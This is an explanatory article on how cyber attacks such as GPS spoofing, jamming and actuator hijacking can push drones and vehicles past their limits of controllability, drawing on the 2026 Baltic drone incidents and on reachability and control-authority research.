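# Keeping autonomous systems within their limits of controllability under cyber attack

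## What are the limits of controllability, and how can a cyber attack breach them?

An autonomous system, such as a drone, a driverless car, a crewless ship or a spacecraft, steers itself. Many times a second, it measures its own motion and corrects any deviation from its intended path. The corrections work only while the motors, brakes or control surfaces are strong enough for the situation. If a car is too fast and too close to a wall, it will hit the wall whatever its computer commands. A limit of controllability is the point beyond which no command can prevent such a failure. Engineers have long calculated these limits for gusts, worn parts and breakdowns. A cyber attack lets an opponent weaken the controls, falsify the measurements or change the orders, sometimes without setting off an alarm. False radio signals count as cyber attacks, as malicious code does, because both corrupt the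 information that the system uses to steer.

In the most public case of 2026, some of the long-range drones that Ukraine sends against Russian ports and refineries near the Baltic have ended up in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all NATO members. Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO*, reported Lithuania's accusation that Russia steers them there by spoofing, which means broadcasting counterfeit satellite signals that a drone's receiver accepts as real. Jamming, a cruder attack, drowns the real signals in noise so that the receiver cannot fix its position. On 7 May drones hit a fuel depot in Latvia, 40 kilometres from the Russian border, and damaged four empty tanks, according to Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*. Twelve days later a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down another drone over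 Estonia. The incursions continued into November, with at least four more drones on a single night, according to Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*.

In most cases Kyiv and the Baltic governments agree that the drones are Ukrainian and that Russian interference threw them off course. The dispute is over intent and method. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said the diversion in May was deliberate. Darius Kuliesius of Lithuania's communications regulator said Russia had 36 spoofing antennae in its exclave of Kaliningrad, up from three in early 2025, with a reach of 450 kilometres (Reuters, *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says*, 2026). He did not explain how the reach was measured, and the number of antennae is evidence of what Russia could do but does not show that it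 steered a particular drone. Russia denies the interference altogether, and its foreign ministry asked for "at least some evidence" (Antonov, *Russia says Europe should show proof of claims about jamming GPS signals*, 2026).

Some observers who have no sympathy for Moscow also doubt that the drones were steered. Marek Kohv, a security researcher in Estonia who has seen the wreckage, thinks the Russians mainly jam signals. He pointed out in BB.LV's *Lost or Redirected?* (2026) that some of the drones came down in random places. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives* likewise calls claims of systematic takeover "likely exaggerated" and considers navigation errors caused by interference the more plausible explanation in most cases. To understand why it matters whether a drone was jammed or steered, one has to know how it works inside.

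### The control loop of one drone

A long-range drone of this type carries a satellite receiver, gyroscopes, a clock, and instruments for speed and air pressure. Software combines the readings from these sensors into an estimate of the drone's state at a given moment, which includes its position, speed and attitude (which way it points and how it is tilted). The mission planner chooses goals, routes, speeds and timing; on a simple drone it may be little more than a route programmed before launch. The controller compares the estimated state with the next stretch of the route and calculates a correction. Actuators, here the engine and the movable surfaces on the wings and tail, carry out the correction. The drone moves, the sensors take new readings, and the loop repeats.

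The controller acts on an estimate of the system's state, not the true state. A drone that navigates by gyroscopes and other on-board instruments accumulates errors in this estimate as it flies, especially when it manoeuvres. Satellite fixes reduce these errors. Without them, the estimate drifts even though every part of the control loop still runs as designed. A steady heading error of two degrees puts a drone about 17 kilometres off course after 500 kilometres. If it is flying along a border, that is enough to take it into another country without anyone steering it there.

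Cars have the same loop. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) starts from the usual division into perception, planning and control, then adds a separate layer for the software that merges the sensor readings, because an attacker can corrupt the merging while every sensor works properly.

### Authority, envelope and margin

Control authority is the force, torque or acceleration that the actuators can still produce on command. The controllable envelope is the set of states from which the available control can keep the system within its safety limits. The margin is how much control authority, distance or time remains before the system leaves that envelope.

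For example, suppose a car is doing 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry 40 metres ahead, and its brakes can slow it by up to 8 metres per second every second. Full braking stops it in 25 metres, so the margin in distance is 15 metres. The margin in time is three-quarters of a second, which is how long the car can hold its speed before it has to brake fully. In control authority, stopping in exactly 40 metres would use 5 of the 8 units of braking and leave 3 in reserve. Once the lorry is closer than 25 metres at this speed, the car is outside the envelope and braking can no longer prevent a collision, though a passenger would not yet notice anything wrong.

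An aircraft's envelope has many more dimensions than this, and calculating it takes substantial mathematics. It also depends on which safety limits are specified. The drones that crossed into Latvia were well inside their envelope throughout if the only limit is "stay in the air", but if the limit is "stay out of NATO airspace", they left it shortly before the border. At 50 metres per second, a drone banked at 30 degrees turns with a radius of about 440 metres, so one heading straight for the border could still have turned away half a kilometre before it. The drones that reached the depot flew on for 40 kilometres. They still had ample control authority, but their position estimates were wrong.

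The route also matters, because a drone flying beside a border can cross it after a small navigation error. A senior Swedish military source claimed in Reuters' *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026) that Ukraine deliberately flies drones close to the Baltic border because Russia would hesitate to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies this.

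### Three ways across the limit

The same car shows how an attack can breach the limit. In each row below, the lorry is 40 metres away and the controller assumes that its brakes and range sensor are working correctly.

| Situation | Stopping distance | True margin | Margin the controller calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 25 m | 15 m | 15 m |
| Brakes reduced to half strength | 50 m | none (10 m short) | 15 m |
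| Range sensor reads 20 m too far | 25 m | 15 m | 35 m |
| Orders changed, speed now 30 m/s | 56 m | none (16 m short) | none (16 m short) |

An actuator attack reduces the controller's authority by making motors, control surfaces or brakes act against its commands. With the brakes at half strength, the envelope shrinks until the car is outside it, even though the car's speed and position have not changed. Tsai and colleagues warn that interfering with steering or braking can alter a vehicle's dynamics in ways that are hard to detect. The crudest version in the Baltic theatre is Krasukha-4, a Russian system that can supposedly burn out a drone's electronics with a directed pulse, after which control may fail completely. BB.LV noted that even a precise hit does not guarantee this, and that shooting the drone down is easier.

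A sensor attack, such as spoofing, falsifies the measurements without changing the envelope. The car in the third row is safe for now, but when its true margin reaches zero, the controller will still calculate a margin of 20 metres. The car will therefore brake too late, even though its brakes work.

The remaining route for an attacker is to change the system's orders, through the software, the communication link or the mission plan. The sensors and brakes can both be sound while the system carries out an instruction that takes it beyond its limits of controllability. As the table shows, the calculated margin is still correct after a change of orders, so a separate check on the commands could catch the problem, provided that the attacker has not reached the check as well. Some drones offer little opportunity for this kind of attack because they follow a stored route and have no radio link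 to take over.

### Residuals, detectors and stealthy attacks

The usual defence against false measurements is to compare them with predictions. A model of the vehicle predicts each sensor's next reading from the last estimated state and the commands sent since then. The difference between the actual and predicted readings is called the residual, and a test called a detector raises an alarm when the residual passes a threshold.

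In an example from BB.LV, a drone's satellite receiver places it at Tver while its own instruments place it near Pskov, more than 400 kilometres to the west. Any sensible threshold would flag that discrepancy, and the drone can then drop the satellite signal and fly on its own instruments until it picks up a reliable one. Tsai and colleagues formalise the test for cars. A function *f* compares an observed driving pattern *s* with a stored model *M* of normal behaviour and returns a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for stranger patterns. The alarm sounds when *f*(*s*, *M*) exceeds the threshold. They caution that an inaccurate model causes false alarms, missed attacks or both.

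The detector's threshold cannot be zero, because sensors are noisy, wind pushes the vehicle about, and the instruments that supply the prediction drift. Designers have to allow for some difference between measurements and predictions even when there is no attack, and an attacker can exploit that allowance. A stealthy attack keeps the residual below the threshold, for example with a false position that departs from the true one so gradually that each new reading looks plausible. The estimate follows the false position, and the controller steers the vehicle off its intended course to keep the estimated position on it.

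This makes the Baltic incidents harder to interpret. A jammed drone drifts in much the same way as one that detects crude spoofing and falls back on its own instruments. An attacker has a chance of choosing where a drone goes only if the drone fails to reject the spoofed signals. Wreckage alone cannot show which of these happened. Recordings of the signals and the drone's flight data could, but most public accusations have come without them.

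### Failed missions and hijackings

Strictly, loss of controllability means that no available control can keep the system within its safety limits. People often use the phrase in two other senses.

One is a failed mission. A drone that loses its satellite signal, misses the refinery and lands in a forest may have been flyable until it landed. It needed a better position estimate or an order to turn back, and stronger actuators would not have helped. If Kohv is right, most of the Baltic cases look like this.

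In the other case, a hijacking, the system remains fully controllable, but by someone else. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* notes that spoofing can in some cases send a drone to specific coordinates. The margin is a poor measure of danger here, because a hijacker who wants the aircraft intact will keep it well inside its flight envelope. If Russia did this over Latvia, we would expect the drones to arrive at targets worth hitting, such as an oil depot.

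There is a more innocent explanation for the hit on the depot, though. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian forces' competence centre for unmanned systems, suggested that the drones carried software that recognises targets by their appearance, and that Latvian oil tanks resemble Russian ones. He based this on both drones having hit the same point, according to European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026). Just Security instead reports that three drones crossed the border, and that one exploded at the depot, one crashed in a field and one flew out again. If only one drone hit the tanks, there is no coincidence for Kairišs to explain, and much less reason to suspect that anyone aimed it.

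### The British programme that posed the question

TAS-S, the security project (or "node") of the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, framed the problem roughly as how to measure the limits of control under attack and how to report them to the part of the system that plans the mission. The project ran at Lancaster and Cranfield universities from November 2020 to April 2024 with £3,011,796 of public money, and its partners included Airbus, BAE Systems and Thales, according to Cranfield University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security*.

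The researchers divided the operation of an autonomous system into three "surfaces" that an attacker might reach: mission, control and communication. Gokhan Inalhan of Cranfield led the work on control. TAS-S's *Research Strand 2* proposed a control system that learns while it operates and keeps track of the boundaries of its safe states, and of its available controls, as both change. TAS-S's *RS2*, a poster on the same strand, added that the system should also give the mission surface quantified safety and feedback "when the limits of secure controllability are compromised".

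According to the final report from TAS-S (2024), the control strand mostly produced work on navigation. Its researchers built a system that estimates a vehicle's movement from cameras, a laser scanner and inertial sensors, compares the result with the satellite position, and stops using the satellite signal when the two disagree. They tested it on the bench with KITTI, a public set of recordings from a car, which cannot show how a vehicle would have behaved after the switch. TAS-S called the detection robust but gave no rate of missed attacks or false alarms in its summary of the work. Cameras can be attacked too. In a 2026 vehicle test on the QCar, a small research car, Tsai and colleagues blinded the depth camera and showed that their detector could pick up the attack.

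The Cranfield group also built a drone that scans the ground for places to land. It divides the terrain into a grid, rejects cells that are too steep or too rough, and keeps the nearest safe one in reserve. When the flight computer or a human operator declares an emergency, the drone diverts there. The group tested the site finder in outdoor flights. Of everything the strand built, this comes closest to the promised feedback, because an emergency in flight changes the plan. With colleagues on the communication side, Cranfield researchers showed how drones flying together can derive shared encryption keys from their motion. In simulation and in tests with real drones, published in 2024, the keys agreed about 90% of the time. This protects the link between the drones but has no bearing on how near either of them is to its limit.

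The final report's summary of the strand describes no method for calculating the edge of the controllable envelope during an attack, and no margin that the controller passes to the mission planner. TAS-S also acknowledged that much of its research had assumed attackers who were benevolent, negligent or not very capable, and who attacked only occasionally. Its researchers left open the challenge of a persistent, adaptive opponent who sets out to undermine a system's positioning. Ukraine's drones now face an opponent much like this on their way to the Baltic ports.

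## How is the controllable envelope calculated?

TAS-S reported no method for finding the edge of the envelope under attack, but control theory has had the basic tools for decades. One approach calculates which forces and torques the actuators can still produce. It is quick and suits a hovering drone. The other identifies the states from which some command can still prevent a failure. It covers far more situations, but the computation required grows very fast with the complexity of the vehicle.

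### The rank test

The engineer Rudolf Kalman developed the classic test of controllability around 1960. It applies to linear systems, in which the state *x* changes at the rate *Ax* + *Bu*. The matrix *A* describes how the system moves by itself, and *B* describes how the control inputs *u* affect it. For a system with *n* state variables, one writes the matrices *B*, *AB*, *A*²*B* and so on, up to *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*, side by side as a single matrix and finds its rank, which is the number of linearly independent columns. If the rank equals *n*, the inputs can steer the system from any state to any other.

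A car on a straight road has two state variables, position and speed. The engine and brakes change the speed directly, and the speed then changes the position, so the inputs can move the state in two independent directions. The rank is therefore 2, and the car passes the test. But it would pass however weak its brakes were, even with a lorry five metres ahead, because the test puts no limit on the size of the inputs.

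Du, Quan and colleagues (2014), in *Controllability Analysis for Multirotor Helicopter Rotor Degradation and Failure*, showed how badly this can mislead. They analysed a model of a 1.5-kilogram hexacopter (a six-rotor drone) with eight state variables: altitude, roll, pitch, yaw (the direction it faces) and the rates at which these four change. Neighbouring rotors spin in opposite directions so that their twisting effects on the body cancel out. With all six rotors working, the rank is 8. It is still 8 when one rotor fails, but the hexacopter is then uncontrollable.

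The reason is that a rotor can push up but cannot pull down. If the front rotor fails, the torque equations imply that the craft can hover level without turning only if the rear rotor, opposite the failed one, also produces no lift. The other four can carry the weight, so the craft can hover in still air. But if a gust pushes the nose down, the craft needs more lift at the front than at the back. The rear rotor's lift is already zero and cannot go lower. The two rotors beside the failed one can raise the nose, but only by also turning the craft, because they spin in the same direction. The craft can still lower its nose without turning.

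The rank test is reliable for this model only if the hover point lies strictly inside the set of forces and torques that the rotors can produce, so that there is some control to spare in every direction. A dead rotor puts the hover point exactly on the boundary of that set.

### The available control authority index

Du and colleagues quantified this observation. Each combination of rotor lifts produces a total thrust and three torques (roll, pitch and yaw), which define a point in four-dimensional space. The points for all combinations within the rotors' limits fill a solid with flat faces. At the hover point, thrust equals weight and all three torques are zero. The available control authority index is the radius of the largest ball centred on the hover point that fits inside the solid. If the hover point lies outside the solid, the index is negative. The craft is controllable near hover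 if and only if the rank is 8 and the index is greater than zero.

Du and colleagues calculate it by taking the rotors three at a time, which gives 20 combinations for six rotors. Each combination fixes the direction of a pair of parallel faces, and the radius is the distance to the nearest face.

For this hexacopter one can check the answer by hand. Let *f*₁ and *f*₄ be the lifts of the front and rear rotors, *M* the pitch torque and *N* the yaw torque. Each rotor sits 0.275 metres from the centre and produces a yaw torque of 0.1 newton-metres for every newton of lift. Whatever the other four rotors do,

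*N*/0.1 − 2*M*/0.275 = 3(*f*₄ − *f*₁).

Each rotor can lift at most 6.125 newtons, so with all six working the right-hand side ranges from −18.375 to +18.375. Dividing 18.375 by √((1/0.1)² + (2/0.275)²) gives a distance of 1.4861, which matches the index that Du and colleagues report for the intact craft. If the front rotor fails, *f*₁ is zero and the right-hand side can no longer be negative, so the distance in that direction falls to zero and the index does too.

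The craft does better if some rotors spin the other way. The alternating arrangement is written PNPNPN, where P is a clockwise rotor and N an anticlockwise one. Du and colleagues also analysed PPNNPN, an arrangement from earlier work.

| Failed rotor | Index, PNPNPN | Index, PPNNPN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4861 | 1.1295 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.7221 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.4510 |
| 5 or 6 | 0 | 0 |

PPNNPN keeps the craft controllable after four of the six possible failures, but it lowers the index by about a quarter when nothing has failed. The same calculation works for a rotor that has lost only part of its lift. It does not cover a rotor that an attacker is driving against the controller, which is a harder case than a rotor that has stopped working.

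### How far to trust the index

The ball combines thrust, measured in newtons, with torque, measured in newton-metres, and a distance that combines the two has no physical meaning of its own. In the example above, the nearest face involves only torques, so the index of 1.4861 is in newton-metres. If torque were measured in newton-centimetres, that face would be 148.61 away. A limit on thrust would then be nearer, and the index would be at most about 15, the craft's weight in newtons, although the drone itself would be the same. Changing the units does not affect whether the index is above zero. Its size is useful for comparing failures of one craft in one set of units, but not as a universal score.

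Whether a craft is controllable also depends on what one wants to control. In *Controllability Analysis and Degraded Control for a Class of Hexacopters*, Du, Quan and Cai (2013) gave up control of yaw, so the craft only had to stay level and hold its height while spinning freely. They proved that this is possible after any single rotor failure if each rotor can lift more than 5/18 of the craft's weight. (For one common way of sharing the lift among the rotors, the condition is also necessary.) Their hexacopter needed 4.2 newtons of lift per rotor and had 6.1. In a 2013 flight test, they switched off one rotor, and the hexacopter stayed level until a pilot landed it by remote control. In a simulation with rotors slightly too weak to meet the condition, the hexacopter went out of control.

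In *Fault Tolerant Control of Multirotor UAV for Piloted Outdoor Flights*, Narasimhan, de Visser and colleagues (2020) later flew a quadrotor, a drone designed for four rotors, with only three propellers attached. They flew it indoors and outdoors using only its own sensors. With one propeller missing, the drone can tilt itself in one direction but not the opposite one. But because it spins fast, that direction sweeps through a full circle, and the errors cancel out over each turn.

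So a drone with an index of zero may still be able to land but be useless for a mission that requires pointing a camera, and whoever sets the safety limits has to decide which ability matters. Narasimhan and colleagues also found that the room for tilting shrinks as the drone needs more thrust, so a damaged drone has more control authority in a descent than in a climb. That is a good reason to tell the mission planner about the damage early.

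A more basic gap is that the index describes the actuators near hover and does not account for the drone's position or velocity. A healthy hexacopter two metres above the ground and falling at 20 metres per second has the same index as one hovering at a safe height.

### From forces to states

Calculating an envelope that includes position and speed starts with the set of safe states, such as those in which the car is not touching the obstacle. This set includes states in which the car has not hit anything yet but is already too close to stop, so those have to be discarded.

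The remaining states form the controllable envelope. Mathematicians call it the viability kernel when the system must be able to stay within its limits indefinitely. From every state in the kernel, at least one available command leads to another state in the kernel, so the system never has to leave. Any set with this property is called control-invariant, and the kernel is the largest such set within the safety limits. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to describe faults. It notes that a loss of road grip changes which states the vehicle can reach but does not necessarily move the boundary of the safe states. The kernel then shrinks away from an obstacle even though the obstacle has not moved.

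One can also calculate the same boundary by working backwards from failure. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) distinguish the backward reachable set, which contains the states that can lead to failure at exactly the end of a chosen period, from the backward reachable tube, which contains the states that can lead to failure at any time during it. For example, a drone that crosses a narrow strip of forbidden airspace may be out on the far side after ten seconds. The ten-second set would then miss the drone's starting state, but the tube would include it.

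The tube is therefore the right set to calculate for safety. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines it as the states from which the system will inevitably fail under the worst disturbance, whatever the controls do. Every state outside the tube is recoverable, at least for the chosen period. Forward calculations are narrower in scope. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that a forward reachable set is suited to checking one particular starting set, whereas a backward reachable set classifies states in general as safe or unsafe.

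### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

The standard way to calculate the tube is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which treats safety as a game between the controller and a disturbance. The disturbance stands for anything that pushes the system about, such as wind, slopes or other vehicles, up to a stated limit.

The calculation begins with a function *g*(*x*) that measures how far a state is from failure. It is positive outside the failure region and zero or negative inside. For a drone near a mast, *g* could be the distance to the mast. Each possible flight is scored by the smallest value of *g* along the way. The controller acts to maximize this score, and the disturbance acts to minimize it. The value function *V*(*τ*, *x*) is the score when both act optimally for a time *τ*. If *V* is positive, the controller can avoid failure for that long; otherwise, the state belongs to the tube.

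The calculated envelope depends on the order in which the control and the disturbance are chosen. In the usual formulation, described in *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), the disturbance can depend on the control applied so far but not on future control. This gives the disturbance a slight advantage, which makes the calculated envelope cautious. It may be too cautious for ordinary wind, which doesn't deliberately oppose the control. The assumption is closer to reality for an attacker, as long as the attacker cannot exceed the limits the designer set for the disturbance.

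Trying out every possible flight would take for ever. Instead, the method works back from the end of the period. With no time left, nobody can do anything, so *V*(0, *x*) = *g*(*x*). Adding a little more time, one asks how fast the controller can increase the value while the disturbance pushes against it. This rate is the Hamiltonian:

*H* = max over controls, min over disturbances, of ∇*V* · *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*).

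Here *f* is the rate at which the state changes, and the gradient ∇*V* points in the direction in which the value rises fastest. In the form used by Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, the value function has to satisfy

max{∂*V*/∂*τ* − *H*, *V* − *g*} = 0.

The first term makes *V* follow the game when the flight's closest approach to failure is still ahead. The second keeps *V* from exceeding the current distance to failure, since the closest approach cannot be farther from failure than the starting point. Solving the equation gives both the envelope and a way to stay inside it, because the control that achieves the maximum in *H* is the best evasive action in each state.

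### The stopping-distance curve

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, one can solve the equation on paper. Let *x* be the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed and *a* the strongest braking. There is no disturbance, and failure means reaching the obstacle while still moving, so *g* is simply *x*. The best control is full braking, which uses up *v*²/2*a* metres. If the period is long enough for the car to stop,

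*V* = *x* − *v*²/2*a*.

The edge of the envelope is the curve where *V* is zero, or *x* = *v*²/(2*a*). At 10 metres per second, with braking of 4 metres per second squared, the edge is 12.5 metres from the obstacle. For a car at the same speed 20 metres from the obstacle, *V* is 7.5, which is its margin in metres. At 20 metres per second, the edge is 50 metres from the obstacle, because doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance.

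This satisfies the equation. If the car brakes with strength *b*, the value changes at the rate −*v* + *bv*/*a*, which is negative for any *b* below *a* and zero at full braking. Full braking therefore preserves the car's margin, and any other command reduces it.

The envelope in this example will be wrong if the calculation covers too short a period or leaves out disturbances. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 2.5 seconds and 12.5 metres to stop. It travels 8 metres in the first second of full braking, so a calculation that covers only that second would put the edge at 8 metres and classify a car 10 metres away as controllable, although it is bound to crash. If a downhill slope can take away 1 of the 4 units of braking, the edge moves from 12.5 metres to 16.7. A full margin budget also has to include the time it takes to detect the problem and react.

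### Estimating the envelope in flight after damage

These calculations assume that the braking strength, or its equivalent for an aircraft, is known. After damage or an attack, it may not be. The system then has to measure what its controls can still do and recalculate the envelope.

If the controller commands 4 units of braking but the car slows by only 2, the edge of the envelope at 10 metres per second moves from 12.5 metres to 25. Measurements are never exact, so a cautious design uses the lowest plausible braking figure. If that figure is 1.8, the edge is at 27.8 metres.

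Aircraft need the same procedure with more unknowns. In a version for drones described by Narasimhan and colleagues, software relates small changes in each rotor's speed to the resulting changes in acceleration and rotation. The software predicts the next change from its current estimate of each rotor's effect, compares the prediction with the measurement, and corrects the estimate in proportion to the error. If the drone's behaviour is changing, the software can give older measurements progressively less weight, using a setting called the forgetting factor. A low forgetting factor lets the estimate adapt quickly but can make it unstable.

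Given the new estimates, a flight computer can recalculate the control authority index, which takes 20 short calculations for a hexacopter. It could also look up the result in a map made in advance. Du and colleagues made one that shows which combinations of wear on three of the rotors leave their hexacopter controllable, in steps of 4% of each rotor's strength. An envelope that includes position and speed is much harder to recalculate in flight, so the realistic options are a library of envelopes prepared for different kinds of damage, or a fast approximation.

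There is little evidence that this can be done in flight. Narasimhan and colleagues updated their model from recorded data between flights and left the in-flight version for future work. The method gets information only when the controls move, so straight and level flight provides little evidence of how much control authority the craft has left. Testing the controls deliberately can be dangerous near the edge of the envelope. A sensor attack that falsified acceleration measurements would also make the calculated envelope wrong.

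### Why exact calculation fails

For most vehicles, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation must be solved numerically. The conventional method divides the range of each state variable into steps and calculates the value at every point of the resulting grid. Givens and colleagues used 81 steps per variable for a problem with three variables, or 531,441 points. With six variables, the same spacing needs 280 billion points, which take up more than a terabyte at four bytes each. A drone model with 13 variables would need about 6 × 10²⁴ points. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) concluded that this exponential growth makes direct use of the method intractable in most cases.

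Some problems can be split into smaller ones. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (2015) gives exact solutions for systems whose parts move independently. Using relative coordinates can also reduce the number of variables. Two aircraft that each have a position and a heading make six variables, but whether they collide depends only on their relative position and heading, which takes three. Few damaged vehicles allow such simplifications. Solanki and colleagues also note that grids lose accuracy at sharp creases in the value function, and that it is hard to know in advance how fine a grid needs to be.

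### Learned approximations

A neural network, which is an adjustable formula that takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of *V*, can replace the grid. DeepReach, published by Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin in 2021, trains the network by picking states at random, measuring how badly its estimates violate the Hamilton–Jacobi equation there, and adjusting it to reduce the violation. The memory required depends on the size of the network, so a problem with 13 variables becomes manageable.

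The network's estimate of *V* is never exact, and overestimates are more harmful because they can make a state look safe when failure is already unavoidable, whereas underestimates only make the system brake or turn away unnecessarily. DeepReach penalises both errors equally. In a simulated six-variable pursuit between two aircraft, Givens and colleagues found that it classed 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe.

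Their own method, ConDR, biases the errors toward caution. Its formula subtracts a positive amount from *g*, so the estimate can never exceed the present distance to failure. Training penalises the network unless its outputs satisfy the equation with a safety margin of *ε*. Another penalty stops it from classifying every state as unsafe, as happened when Givens and colleagues left that penalty out. In the pursuit simulation, ConDR missed only 0.06% of the unsafe states, but it misclassified slightly more safe states as unsafe, 0.65% against 0.32%.

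But a small error rate does not guarantee a safe flight. Givens and colleagues used the learned functions to override an aircraft's commands when it came near the edge of the envelope. Every simulated flight started from a position where perfect control would have avoided a collision. Against a pursuer trained to cause one, 16% of the flights collided with no override, 9.8% with DeepReach and 7.8% with ConDR. Collisions still occurred with the override because the aircraft keeps flying along the edge of the envelope, where the errors are.

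### What recent work can guarantee

The strongest guarantee is a proof that covers every state in a region. Solanki and colleagues used a solver that either finds a state where the network violates the equation by more than a stated amount or proves that there is none. From this they derived a bound *ε* on the error, so the true value lies within *ε* of the network's answer. Subtracting *ε* from that answer therefore gives a safe envelope. Their example had only position and speed, much like the braking car, and used a network with just 16 neurons. Proving the final bound took 92 minutes. The solver limits how large the network can be, so the method is a long way from handling a complete drone.

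By October 2026, *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) had reached six variables by proving something narrower. The paper fixes a backup controller in advance, then proves that every state in the learned set respects the safety limits and that the backup controller never takes the system out of that set. Its training method finds whole regions where the proof would fail and corrects the network there before running the verifier.

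| System | State variables | Share of the safe region certified | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 97% | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 95% | 1,287 s |
| Small racing car | 4 | 62% | 1,729 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 45% | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 70% | 1,732 s |

These are average results from simulation. Clement and colleagues also tested a one-tenth-scale car, which steered around six obstacles on a track it had not driven before. The "safe region" in the table means the states that the backup controller can handle, so the true envelope may be larger. The proof is about a learned model of the vehicle, so it applies to the real vehicle only where the model is accurate, and no proof about the model can establish that accuracy.

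For larger systems the guarantees are statistical. Researchers usually draw states at random from the learned envelope, simulate what happens from each, and count the failures. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) applies this procedure to a simulated three-variable robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. Whenever a new obstacle appears, a network recomputes the envelope, and new sampling certifies the largest part of it that passes. The method allows for disturbances by adding a safety distance, which grows with time, to each simulated path.

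Their formula requires 1,375 simulated runs without a failure to claim, with 99.9999% confidence, that at most 1% of the states in the envelope are unsafe. If there are failures, one can test a smaller envelope. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) shrinks the envelope by subtracting from the learned value a fixed correction large enough to reach the desired probability of safety. The learned evasive action may also do worse than the learned value predicts, so Tabbara (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, uses sampling to calibrate when the system should switch to that action.

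Most of this work uses one of two statistical methods, conformal prediction or scenario optimisation. According to *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), they yield identical estimates when set up in the same way, although their guarantees have different interpretations. Choosing between them therefore does not make the envelope safer. A more serious objection is that a set can contain a new sample with the promised probability and still be far from the full reachable set (*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, 2026).

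This is a particular weakness under attack. A guarantee that covers 99% of states is reassuring if the system ends up in a random state, but an attacker who can influence how the vehicle moves has good reason to look for the other 1%.

The model can also become wrong after the certificate is issued. Givens and colleagues tested this in simulation by making the pursuer faster and the other aircraft slower than the model assumed. ConDR's collision rate stayed level until the change in speed roughly matched the safety allowance *ε*, and then it rose. The largest allowance they tried covered a change of about 10%. As the allowance grew, the learned envelope fitted the true one less closely. An attack that disables one of a hexacopter's six rotors takes away a sixth of its total lift at once, so an envelope learned with all six working would no longer be reliable.

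## How much control authority can an attacker take before the system is lost?

A hexacopter with a dead rotor loses that rotor's lift. If an attacker drives the rotor instead, the controller loses the lift and must also use some of the other rotors' lift to counteract what the attacker does with it. For example, suppose a craft moves along a line and has three thrusters, each of which can push forwards or backwards with up to one unit of force. Together they give 3 units, or 2 if one fails. If an attacker takes one over, the other two must hold one unit back to cancel its thrust, so the controller can count on only 1.

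If the craft's speed is proportional to its thrust, as in a thick liquid, a trip now takes up to three times as long. In space, thrust determines acceleration instead, so a trip that starts and ends at rest takes up to 1.7 times as long (the square root of 3). If the craft has only two thrusters and one is hostile, the attacker can cancel every push, and the craft may never reach its target.

Each hijacked thruster takes away two units of usable thrust, its own and the unit needed to cancel it, so the craft is lost once the attacker controls half the total. In more dimensions, the same calculation applies to each direction separately, and the craft is lost if the attacker controls half the thrust in any one of them. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) develops the general theory for linear systems.

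### The authority left after cancelling the attack

Bouvier and Ornik split the actuators into two groups and write the motion as

*ẋ* = *Ax* + *Bu* + *Cw*.

The matrix *B* describes the effect of the actuators that the controller still commands, and *u* is the controller's input to them. The matrix *C* describes the effect of the hijacked actuators, and the attacker chooses their input *w*. Each actuator's input can take any value between −1 and 1. *BU* is the set of all pushes the controller can produce, and *CW* is the set of those the attacker can produce.

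The authority that remains is the set

*Z* = {*z* in *BU* : *z* − *Cw* is in *BU* for every possible *w*}.

A push *z* belongs to *Z* if the controller can produce it as the net push whatever the attacker does. The controller commands *Bu* = *z* − *Cw*, which cancels the attacker's push *Cw* and adds *z*. The set *Z* is called a Minkowski difference. For example, if the controller can push with up to 2 units along each of two axes, *BU* is a square. If the attacker can push with up to 1 unit along the first axis only, *Z* is a rectangle that reaches 1 unit along the first axis and 2 along the second.

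In a theorem published in 1974, Otomar Hájek showed that the attacked system can reach the zero state at time *T* against every possible attack if and only if the attacker-free system *ẋ* = *Ax* + *z* can reach it at time *T* using only inputs *z* from *Z*. Bouvier and Ornik extended the result to any target state. This "duality" turns a game against an opponent into an ordinary control problem that can be solved without a grid of states. The control authority index could also be measured inside *Z*.

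If the attacker can produce even one push that the controller cannot match, *Z* is empty. Near the target, the attacker can then drive the state away no matter how the controller responds.

### Conditions for resilience

Bouvier and Ornik call a system resilient to the loss of certain actuators if the remaining ones can bring it from any state to any target, whatever the hijacked ones do. They proved that this requires three things:

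- The rank test, applied to *A* and the directions in *Z*, must give the full number of state variables.
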